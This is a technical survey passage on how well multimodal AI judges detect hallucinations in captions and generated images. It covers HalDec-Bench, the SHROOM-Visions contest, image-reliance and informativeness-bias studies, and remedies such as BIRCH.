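A better prompt can't help with an error that the judge doesn't detect. Hayes and colleagues' judges, for example, missed distorted anatomy even when asked about it directly. Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to know how well it detects real hallucinations. Two large-scale projects from 2026 measured this. HalDec-Bench tests whether judges can tell hallucinated sentences from correct ones, and the SHROOM-Visions contest tests whether they can find the exact words that are wrong.

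### How HalDec-Bench compares judges

Saito and colleagues collected captions from ten captioners, ranging from ShareGPT, an open model from 2023, to GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from the second half of 2025. The images came from MSCOCO and from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. To keep the images varied, the researchers sorted them into 50 groups by similarity and took 40 from each. For a second comparison, they used images generated by five text-to-image models.

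Annotators labelled about 104,000 sentences, of which 16,800 contained a hallucination. The researchers reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators marked as wrong. They later rechecked 539 sentences and found 97% of the labels correct.

The remaining 3% matters most for the best captioners, which make few errors. GPT-5's 2,228 sentences include only about 145 hallucinations. If 3% of the sentences are mislabeled, that is about 67 wrong labels, so even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes.

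Each judge received an image and one sentence, and wrote a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC in percent for ten of the 21 judges on eight of the captioners, ordered from the captioner with the highest share of hallucinated sentences to the one with the lowest:

| Judge | Average | ShareGPT | LLaVA-NeXT | Llama-4 | Qwen-2 | CogVLM | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
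| TripletCLIP | 52.0 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-2 (7B) | 53.2 | 60.2 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 64.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 66.5 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 68.8 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 65.5 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
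| Llama-4 (400B) | 72.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 64.7 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 79.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 54.2 | 75.8 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the best judge on average, although it did little better than chance on its own captions. Two image–text matching models, BLIP and TripletCLIP (a CLIP variant trained on composition), were close to chance for every captioner. BLIP averaged 52.6%.

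A newer model was usually a better choice than a larger one. Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters averaged 62.4%, nine points more than Qwen-2 at the same size. Going from 30 to 235 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family added less than one point.

Gemini-3-Pro, the newest judge in the comparison, came out in November 2025, so these scores don't describe the best judges of late 2026. Later models are probably better judges, since GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o. But captioners are also improving, and the comparison suggests that hallucinations from better captioners are harder to detect.

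Saito and colleagues called an earlier edition of the benchmark AlignBench, so results under that name aren't independent confirmation of these.

### Better captioners make errors that are harder to detect

GPT-5's AUROC as a judge fell from 85.4% on ShareGPT's captions to 72.3% on GPT-4o's. To see what this means in practice, suppose that the judge's scores for correct and hallucinated sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the user chooses a threshold that flags 10% of correct sentences. The real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so the results are only rough estimates. For every 1,000 sentences:

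| Captioner | Hallucinated sentences | Caught by GPT-5 | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 266 | about 155 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | about 27 | 92 |

About two thirds of the judge's flags on ShareGPT's captions would be correct, compared with less than a quarter on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o makes fewer errors, and the judge catches a smaller share of them.

These two effects don't always occur together. CogVLM hallucinated in 8.5% of its sentences, almost the same rate as GPT-4o (8.2%), but GPT-5's AUROC on CogVLM's captions was 85.5%. A captioner's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how easily a judge will detect its errors. Saito and colleagues suggest that capable captioners understand most scenes well and so tend to be wrong only about subtle details.

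No judge exceeded 62.2% on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. The results for captions by Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 are less precise than the others because they use only about 500 images per captioner. With about 145 hallucinations, an AUROC near 70% has a margin of error of roughly ±5 points, not counting error from wrong labels. The ranking of judges for these two captioners is therefore uncertain, but the results do show that no judge was reliable on their captions.

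### Which errors judges miss

Wrong attributes, such as colours and textures, were the most common hallucinations for many captioners, but the judges did worst on direction and number. They often gave high scores to sentences that misstated which way a person was facing or how many objects there were. Judges will therefore probably do better than their averages suggest at detecting mentions of objects that aren't in the image, and worse at checking counts.

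Scores on general benchmarks don't reliably predict these abilities. Qwen3 (235B) and Qwen-2.5 (32B) both beat Llama-4 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, but Llama-4 was the better judge. A model can reason well enough to solve a physics problem from a diagram and still miss visual details in other images, such as which way a dog is looking.

Older tests of hallucination detection aren't much better for choosing a judge. One of them, FOIL, takes captions written by people and replaces one word with a wrong one. The table compares the AUROC on FOIL with the AUROC on real captions:

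| Judge | FOIL | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 89.6% | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 90.3% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 91.8% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.6% | 81.5% | 69.7% |

All four judges score very well on FOIL, where the errors are inserted into captions. Gemma-3 comes second there but last on the real captions. An inserted error often doesn't fit its sentence or clearly contradicts the picture, while a captioner's own errors tend to be plausible, so a judge that scores 90% on inserted errors may still miss many real ones.

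Llama-4 (400B) was the best judge at marking the wrong words, but it was right about only 24.2% of its spans on average, ranging from 34.0% on GPT-4o's captions to 12.0% on GPT-Image-1's images. A judge that is better at flagging wrong sentences isn't necessarily better at finding the wrong words. Llama-4 found the wrong words more reliably in GPT-4o's captions than in ShareGPT's (28.2%), even though it was worse at telling which sentences were wrong in GPT-4o's captions than in ShareGPT's.

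Some of the mismatches may come from the human labels. For "two dogs sit on the left", one annotator might mark "two" and another "two dogs". Saito and colleagues consider these labels more subjective than the annotators' verdicts on whole sentences, so they base their main comparison on sentences.

### Results for generated images

For generated images, the judges checked each sentence of the prompt against the image. The first row of the table shows how often people found that the image got a sentence wrong, and the other rows give the AUROC in percent:

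| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-Image-1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-Image-1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the image got wrong | 65.9% | 20.3% | 12.2% | 9.4% | 9.0% | |
| Gemma (27B) | 63.7 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 68.9 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 83.0 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 69.5 |
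| Qwen3 (235B) | 83.0 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 73.2 |

GPT-5 was the best judge of images from all five models, though only by a small margin for Gemini 3 Pro Image. The comparison didn't include Gemini-3-Pro as a judge. As with captions, the stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. Stable Diffusion's errors were easy to detect, so a test that used only its images would have made several judges look much more reliable than they are.

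These scores are far below the AUROC of 94.5% that Kamath and colleagues got from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on GenEval 2. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. GenEval 2 uses short phrases built from a small vocabulary, with one question for each element. The HalDec-Bench prompts are three or four sentences long, and GPT-4o-mini was told to write where each object is in the picture and which way any animal or person is looking. The test therefore concentrates on position and direction, and direction is one of the judges' weakest points. Users whose prompts rarely specify position or direction may get better results.

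### Filtering with an imperfect judge

A judge that can't reliably sort individual sentences can still improve a large collection if the user keeps only the sentences it scores highest. Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 (109B) score caption sentences and kept the top 20%. For GPT-4o's captions, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%, even though the judge's AUROC on them was only 67.8%. The improvement was larger for weaker captioners such as ShareGPT.

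The filter discards the other 800 sentences, most of which were correct. That loss is acceptable for someone who can easily generate more captions, but it makes the filter useless for someone who has to check every caption on a website. The filter may also favour bland sentences, since judges tend to give high scores to the general statements that open a caption.

The filtered captions also made better training data. The researchers generated five million captions with Qwen-2 and trained CLIP on about one million of them, chosen either at random or by Qwen3's scores. They had CLIP search for the MSCOCO photograph that matched a caption. The right photograph was among the top five results 58.6% of the time after training on the filtered captions, 56.3% after training on the random ones, and 54.5% with no extra training. Filtering helped in three of the four search tests and slightly hurt in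 the other.

### The SHROOM-Visions contest

SHROOM-Visions allows a direct comparison between prompted judges and judges trained for the task. Vázquez and colleagues report that 27 teams took part in English, French, Italian or Chinese. Each team had about 3,800 annotated answers per language for training. Teams had to submit predictions for about 1,200 new answers per language by the end of July 2026. For each character of an answer, their systems estimated the probability that it belonged to a hallucination and named the type of error.

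The ranking is based on three measures, each averaged over answers. The first is overlap, which is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. The second is correlation with the share of annotators who marked each character. The third is a stricter correlation that also requires the right error type.

Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, give the example "There are five apples and a banana" for a picture of exactly three apples. If the annotators mark "five" and "a banana" (12 characters), a system that marks "five" and "banana" has an overlap of 10/12, or 0.83. A system that marks only "five apples" has an overlap of 4/19, or 0.21, although it found one of the two errors.

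Scores for marked spans depend heavily on such rules. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares tests for hallucination detection, shows one prediction scoring from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the measure and on whether annotators mark characters, words or larger units. A score from SHROOM-Visions therefore can't be compared with a span score from HalDec-Bench.

These are some of the English results:

| Team | Method | Correlation | Overlap |
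|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | Groups of prompted judges, and Qwen models trained partly on their output | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| vroom-vroom | Vote among five judges, four of them fine-tuned | 0.533 | 0.448 |
| medusa | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.526 | 0.455 |
| eye-be-am | Prompting alone, without examples | 0.469 | 0.410 |
| Sckwoky | Detector trained on top of Gemma-4-12B | 0.449 | 0.419 |
| IrumS | Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, with rules to locate the words | 0.395 | 0.342 |
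| L1cache | Trained text model that never receives the image | 0.374 | 0.262 |
| SKstars | Prompted Qwen2.5-VL-72B, checked by a fine-tuned 7B model | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Baseline | Marks nothing | 0.155 | 0.155 |

The eye-be-am entry came sixth in English, ahead of many trained systems. In all four languages, its correlation was roughly 75% to 80% of the way from the baseline to the best system. This is a strong result for a method that needs no labelled data, but Vázquez and colleagues don't name the model it used. The other prompted entry, IrumS, scored much lower, which shows that the result depends on the model and the prompt.

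TÜRKSAT's approach also combines prompting with training. The team first had several prompted judges estimate the probabilities, then used their output as some of the training data for smaller models that could replace the judges.

Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test data to see how much the ranking changed. In the English ranking by correlation, TÜRKSAT's 95% interval ran from first to tenth place and eye-be-am's from second to seventeenth. The contest results therefore don't show whether prompting or training is better.

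These intervals may be too wide, however. The baseline's score is the share of answers without human marks, which is 0.155 in English. Ordinary resampling of 1,201 answers would give an interval of about 0.13 to 0.18, but the published interval is 0.03 to 0.30. The resampling must have worked differently, for instance by drawing far fewer answers each time. With ordinary resampling, the gap of 0.085 between TÜRKSAT and eye-be-am would probably be too large to attribute to chance, but chance could still explain gaps of one or two hundredths between neighbouring teams.

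If the annotators left an answer unmarked, a system scores 1 for leaving it unmarked and 0 for marking even one word. This rewards caution, especially when many answers have no marks. In Chinese, where 25.5% of answers had no marks, the baseline scored 0.255. Across all languages, the teams' systems left 34.9% of answers unmarked, compared with 18.5% for the annotators.

The effect is clearest when the English correlation is split by where the answers came from. Some were a random sample of model answers, some were model answers that Gemma 3 had selected as likely to contain certain errors, and some were written by people who put in mistakes on purpose:

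| Team | Random model answers | Selected model answers | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.492 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| vroom-vroom | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.684 |
| L1cache (no image) | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.297 |
| eye-be-am (prompting) | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.562 |
| Baseline | 0.296 | 0.162 | 0.013 |

On the random answers, L1cache did slightly better than the prompted judge, even though it never received the picture. It includes a step for leaving answers unmarked, which helps when 30% of answers have no marks. It probably also learned which kinds of phrases tend to be wrong in model answers. The prompted judge did much better on the answers written by people, where almost every answer contains an error and the error patterns of model answers don't apply.

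The trained systems that used the image also did well on the human-written answers, which their training data didn't include, so training didn't limit them to the errors of the models they had learned from. But they may also rely partly on the wording. On a set of English answers that Kulakov and colleagues used for tuning, their detector scored an overlap of 0.42 when given the right image and 0.30 when given no image. Marking nothing scored 0.21, so about 40% of the detector's advantage over that baseline remained without the image.

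### What prompted judges lack

The contest's scores look low partly because people disagree about which words are wrong. Ehsan and colleagues, who entered as vroom-vroom, found that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of the three annotators. A judge can't predict such marks with certainty, and it loses points for making confident predictions about them.

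Prompted judges are often far too confident. *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted without fine-tuning, with the 7B version fine-tuned on 3,417 English answers. On 50 answers set aside for testing, their overlap scores were almost the same, at 0.513 and 0.509. But the prompted model gave 98.8% of its marks the highest confidence, while all three annotators had agreed on only 8.1% of the marks in the training data. The fine-tuned model had the opposite problem, giving 93.9% of its marks the lowest confidence.

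The near tie on 50 answers is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. Athar and colleagues' combined system scored 0.315 for overlap on the real test, far below either model's result on the small set. They list several possible reasons, including the small sample and the answers written by people. Some of the improvement from tuning a prompt on a few dozen examples will probably disappear on new data.

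The team also tried to correct the confidence values by adjusting them until they occurred as often as in the training data. This matched the overall distribution but did not make the confidence values any better at showing which of the judge's marks were doubtful.

Asking several different judges is a more promising way to get useful confidence values. Ehsan and colleagues counted how many of their five judges had marked each character, and compared this with the number of human annotators who had marked it:

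| Judges that marked the character | Average number of annotators, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.07 |

Characters marked by more judges had also been marked by more people. Keeping only characters that at least two judges marked raised the average correlation on the paper's own test data to 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the best single judge. Requiring three judges lowered the correlation, because many real marks came from a single annotator. Four of the five judges were fine-tuned, so a group of judges that are only prompted might not agree with people as closely.

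### When to pay for a stronger judge, tools or training

Prompting is usually enough for filtering a large collection or checking captions from a fairly weak captioner. When it isn't, switching to a stronger judge is the easiest improvement, since it needs no labelled data and little new code.

Combining two cheaper judges can work almost as well as using GPT-5. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini, the pair's mean AUROC over the eight captioners was about 76.5%, compared with 70.6% and 73.4% for the two alone and 77.9% for GPT-5. On GPT-4o's captions the pair beat GPT-5, by 73.9% to 72.3%. The gain probably comes from the judges making different mistakes. But on Llama-4's captions the pair did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone (72.3% against 73.0%), which Saito and colleagues attribute to the large gap between the two judges on those captions.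 On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, where both judges were weak, the pair reached only 57.9%.

Outside tools are harder to justify as a general upgrade. Saito and colleagues also ran UniHD, which adds an object detector, a text reader and a web search. Its AUROC was 62.6% on GPT-4o's captions and 71.0% on Stable Diffusion's images, while Llama-4 (109B) with a plain prompt reached 67.7% and 81.1%. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed. An object detector can help with counting, but none of UniHD's tools detects which way a person is facing.

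Training makes most sense when the judge will keep receiving the same kind of text and its output has to be exact, such as marked words, error types or confidence values that match a particular group of annotators. Training can require little computing. Athar and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model in about 80 minutes on a machine with three GPUs. Training also makes a smaller model usable, whereas their prompted 72B model needed all three GPUs and about 15 seconds per answer.

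The labels cost much more. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports that, for the data behind SHROOM-Visions, about twelve annotators per language each labeled some 1,250 answers in a month. The labels also tie a trained judge to one definition of hallucination. If a user later decides that calling a man in a blue shirt a teacher is acceptable, they can add one sentence to a prompted judge's instructions, but they may have to collect new labels and retrain a trained judge.

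## Judges that follow the text instead of the image

A judge can reach the right verdict without using the image. If a caption mentions a green fire engine, the claim is unlikely to be true of any photograph, and a judge that rejects it on those grounds will usually be right. To measure how much a judge depends on the image, researchers run it on the same items with and without the image:

image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

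Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran this test on two benchmarks. In both, the judge receives a question about an image and two answers, and picks the better answer. A choice counts as correct if people preferred the same answer. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 such pairs, on tasks from captioning to mathematics. VL-RewardBench has 1,247, including questions likely to cause hallucinations. The table gives accuracy in percent:

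| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 61.12 | 57.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 56.25 | 53.71 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (90B) | 65.28 | 62.46 | 59.46 | 55.44 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 58.95 | 59.96 | 48.83 | 46.31 |

On the first benchmark, GPT-4o lost one point without the image, and LLaVA-1.6 gained one.

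Guessing already gives 50%, so it helps to count only the accuracy above that. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) does this with the formula

share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

For GPT-4o, this ratio is 94% (15.46 ÷ 16.45) on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 71% (7.92 ÷ 11.12) on VL-RewardBench. The image therefore mattered more on VL-RewardBench than the raw differences suggest.

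Some of this is due to the benchmark. In 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people preferred the more informative answer. A rule that always picks that answer would score 68%, which is higher than any judge in the table. When text alone predicts people's preferences this often, even a judge that uses the image well may gain little from it.

Average agreement with people can also stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, had 13 multimodal models label idioms in sentences and told them to ignore any image. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, but agreement with people only fell from 54.4% to 53.7% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

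Newer judges do benefit from the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 judges, under four conditions each, whether a single answer to a question about an image was correct. Replacing the image with a blank one made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of the 44 cases.

### Informativeness bias

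In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly states that the image doesn't show the name. The second gives a name and states that it is written on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer. When the same model answers the question itself, it replies that it can't tell the name from the image.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, for instance with explanations or extra facts. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and decide which was more informative, ignoring accuracy. In a check of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people made the same choice as GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time. The bias is then

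informativeness bias = A₁ − A₂

where A₁ is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, and A₂ is its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one.

Suppose people preferred the more informative answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 63 of those 70 (90%) but on only 9 of the other 30 (30%). The judge's bias is 90 − 30 = 60 points, but its overall accuracy is still 72% because it does badly only on the smaller group of pairs.

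GPT-4o's real figures on MLLM-as-a-Judge were similar. It was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they didn't, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the two figures is a bias of 59.0 points. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, its overall accuracy would fall from about 66% to 56%.

The image reduced the bias in every judge tested, and it improved accuracy more on pairs where the less informative answer was better.

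### Why length does not explain the bias

More informative answers tend to be longer, and earlier work had found that judges prefer long answers. Zou and colleagues measured this length bias as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. To remove most of the difference in length, the researchers then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept only pairs that ended up within five words of each other.

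| Judge | Length bias | Informativeness bias | Informativeness bias at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (90B) | 26.7 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 | 33.7 |

About three quarters of GPT-4o's bias remained, so length can't be the main cause. The figures for the remaining bias may be somewhat too high, however. The padded answer was usually the less informative one, and padding makes an answer repetitive, so a judge may have rejected it for its style.

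### How much of the bias comes from the prompt

The usual instructions for comparing two answers ask the judge to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Only accuracy requires the image, and the other four can favour the more informative answer. A judge that picks a detailed answer with one mistake may be giving those four too much weight. The people who labelled the pairs had the same criteria but gave more weight to accuracy.

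The obvious test is to run the same pairs with a prompt about accuracy alone, which Zou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include. Accuracy also may not explain every preference for a less informative answer, since people sometimes like an answer because it is direct.

Two other experiments suggest that the prompt isn't the whole explanation. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared correct answers with copies that had a visual detail changed, such as a colour or a number. The two versions were about equally informative, so a judge couldn't choose between them by favouring the more detailed one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rate the correct version higher in 30.5% of cases.

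The researchers also asked the model directly about the image. In 14.0% of all cases, it got both the direct question and the comparison wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still failed the comparison. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, but roughly half of the model's errors as a judge seem to come from not using what it could detect in the image.

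Cai and colleagues removed the comparison altogether. Their judges assessed one answer at a time and only had to decide whether it was correct. The answer came either alone or with an explanation that GPT-5.4 mini had written to support it. The table gives the share of answers that each judge rejected, in percent:

| Judge | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, with explanation | Correct answers, no explanation | Correct answers, with explanation |
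|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 4.8 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

On average, explanations made judges reject 12.7 points fewer wrong answers, but also 10.7 points fewer correct ones. Cai and colleagues separated a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its general readiness to reject (c):

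d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For Qwen3-VL-8B, d′ went from 0.58 to 0.74 with explanations, while c fell from −0.53 to −1.30. The judge was no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it accepted both much more often. Averaged over all 14 judges, c also fell clearly, and d′ showed no clear change.

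The rejection rates were low partly because the questions were hard enough that GPT-5.4 mini got many of them wrong. On easier questions with deliberately wrong answers, judges rejected 84% of the answers when they came without an explanation and about 77% when they came with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no drop, so the strongest models may resist explanations when they can easily check the answer themselves.

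Two changes to the prompt helped on average, but their effects varied between judges. Telling the judge to decide conservatively increased rejections of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having it answer the question first increased them by 13%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's.

A caption can also contain explanations, as in "The man is a teacher, since he is pointing at a blackboard". Splitting this into separate claims about the blackboard, the pointing and the profession is safer, because the judge then has to check the supposed evidence as well. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues found that superficial changes to an image can also raise a judge's score for a wrong answer.

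### Correcting the answers before comparing them

If a judge can answer a question correctly but doesn't use that ability when judging, one remedy is to have it first write its own answer to use as a reference. Zou and colleagues tried this, and GPT-4o's bias fell by about ten points. Its overall accuracy also fell slightly, because it rejected correct details that its reference left out. Text-only judges have the same problem with incomplete captions.

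Their own method, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor), builds the reference from the two answers. It has three steps:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. If an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show enough to tell, the correction is "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model can't be confirmed.
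2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor, which keeps all their valid details.
3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

A correct detail that appears in only one answer should survive into the anchor, so it no longer counts against that answer. The results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent, were:

| Method | Overall accuracy | More informative answer preferred by people | Less informative answer preferred by people | Informativeness bias |
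|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

BIRCH improved the accuracy of all eight judges on both benchmarks by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were smaller for weak models such as LLaVA-1.5, which are less able to correct the answers. Having the judge write an ordinary caption first made little difference, probably because such a caption often leaves out the disputed detail.

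The method needs only one extra call because the judge corrects and merges the answers in a single response. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the time per item rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer more than half the time when people preferred the less informative one. Sometimes the anchor is wrong. In one example, the judge kept one answer's mistaken "5.2 million" in the anchor when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was correct but the judge still chose the more detailed answer.

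Zou and colleagues tested BIRCH only on pairs of answers. For a single caption, a user could ask the judge to correct it against the image and list the changes, each a suspected hallucination. This needs testing on correct captions too, since a model asked for corrections may make unnecessary ones.

### MM-JudgeBias

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) extended the image-removal test to other parts of the input. They had 26 models score answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then changed the input in one of nine ways and had the models score the answers again. The score should fall after five of the changes, which remove or replace something essential, and stay the same after the other four, which don't affect the quality of the answer.

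Each group has its own metric. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, then

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) ÷ (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| ÷ max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-Deviation is the drop in an answer's score divided by the largest possible drop. It excludes answers that scored 1 to begin with. If an answer's score drops from 9 to 3 when its image is missing, Bias-Deviation is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Bias-Conformity is 1 if the score stays the same. If a harmless change lowers a score from 8 to 6, Bias-Conformity is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. Higher values are better for both.

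The first five rows of the table give Bias-Deviation and the last four Bias-Conformity. The three named judges all reasoned before scoring:

| Change to the input | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Average of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Question removed | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Black image and no question | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
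| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Minor changes to the image | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Text added to the image | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Almost every judge lowered its score when the answer didn't fit the question, a mismatch it could detect from the text alone. Far fewer did so when the answer didn't fit the image. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 19% of the possible amount for a black image and 30% for an unrelated one, while Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered theirs sharply for both.

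High stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that ignores the image will also ignore changes to it. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained specifically to judge, had some of the best Bias-Conformity values (0.93 to 0.97) but a Bias-Deviation of only 0.15 for a black image.

A judge that reacts poorly to a missing image may still use real ones. GPT-5 mini scored just 0.11 on the black-image test, yet it was the third-best of 21 judges at detecting hallucinations in Saito and colleagues' comparison of captions. It may use an image when it has one and fall back on the text when it doesn't. Such a judge is still dangerous, because it may keep giving high scores without warning when an image fails to load.

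Part of the problem could be that the prompt required a number even when there was nothing to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of the samples and Qwen3-VL-8B for 26%, but the remaining scores showed much the same weaknesses. Telling the judges to inspect the question, image and answer one by one before scoring helped more. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over the nine tests from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65, but hardly changed LLaVA-Critic-7B's.

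### Early sentences and likely sentences

The wording of a caption can influence a judge even when there is no second answer or explanation. Saito and colleagues averaged their judges' scores by each sentence's position in its caption. Sentences near the beginning got higher scores, whether they were correct or hallucinated.

The judges received one sentence at a time, so they can't have favoured the first sentence because of its position. A more likely reason is that captions tend to open with a general description, such as "A busy street with people and shops", and add details later. Saito and colleagues suggest that models prefer general statements because their training data contains so many of them.

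A single threshold may miss more errors in opening sentences than in later ones. If a judge gives a wrong opening sentence 70 and an equally wrong later sentence 50, a threshold of 60 catches only the later error. Splitting the opening sentence into claims may help, because a claim such as "There are shops" is easier to check than an overall impression of a street.

Saito and colleagues also measured how probable each sentence was as language, by combining the probabilities that Llama-4 (400B) assigned to its words into a likelihood for the whole sentence. They paired each sentence with a random image to reduce the image's influence. Hallucinated sentences had higher likelihoods than correct ones, and the result was similar with the right image.

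Captioners may sometimes write what is usual instead of what the image shows. A kitchen usually has a kettle, so "a kettle stands on the stove" is a likely sentence even when the photograph has no kettle. A judge that learned from similar text may find the sentence plausible too and accept it. This would help explain why judges do better on inserted errors than on errors captioners make themselves.

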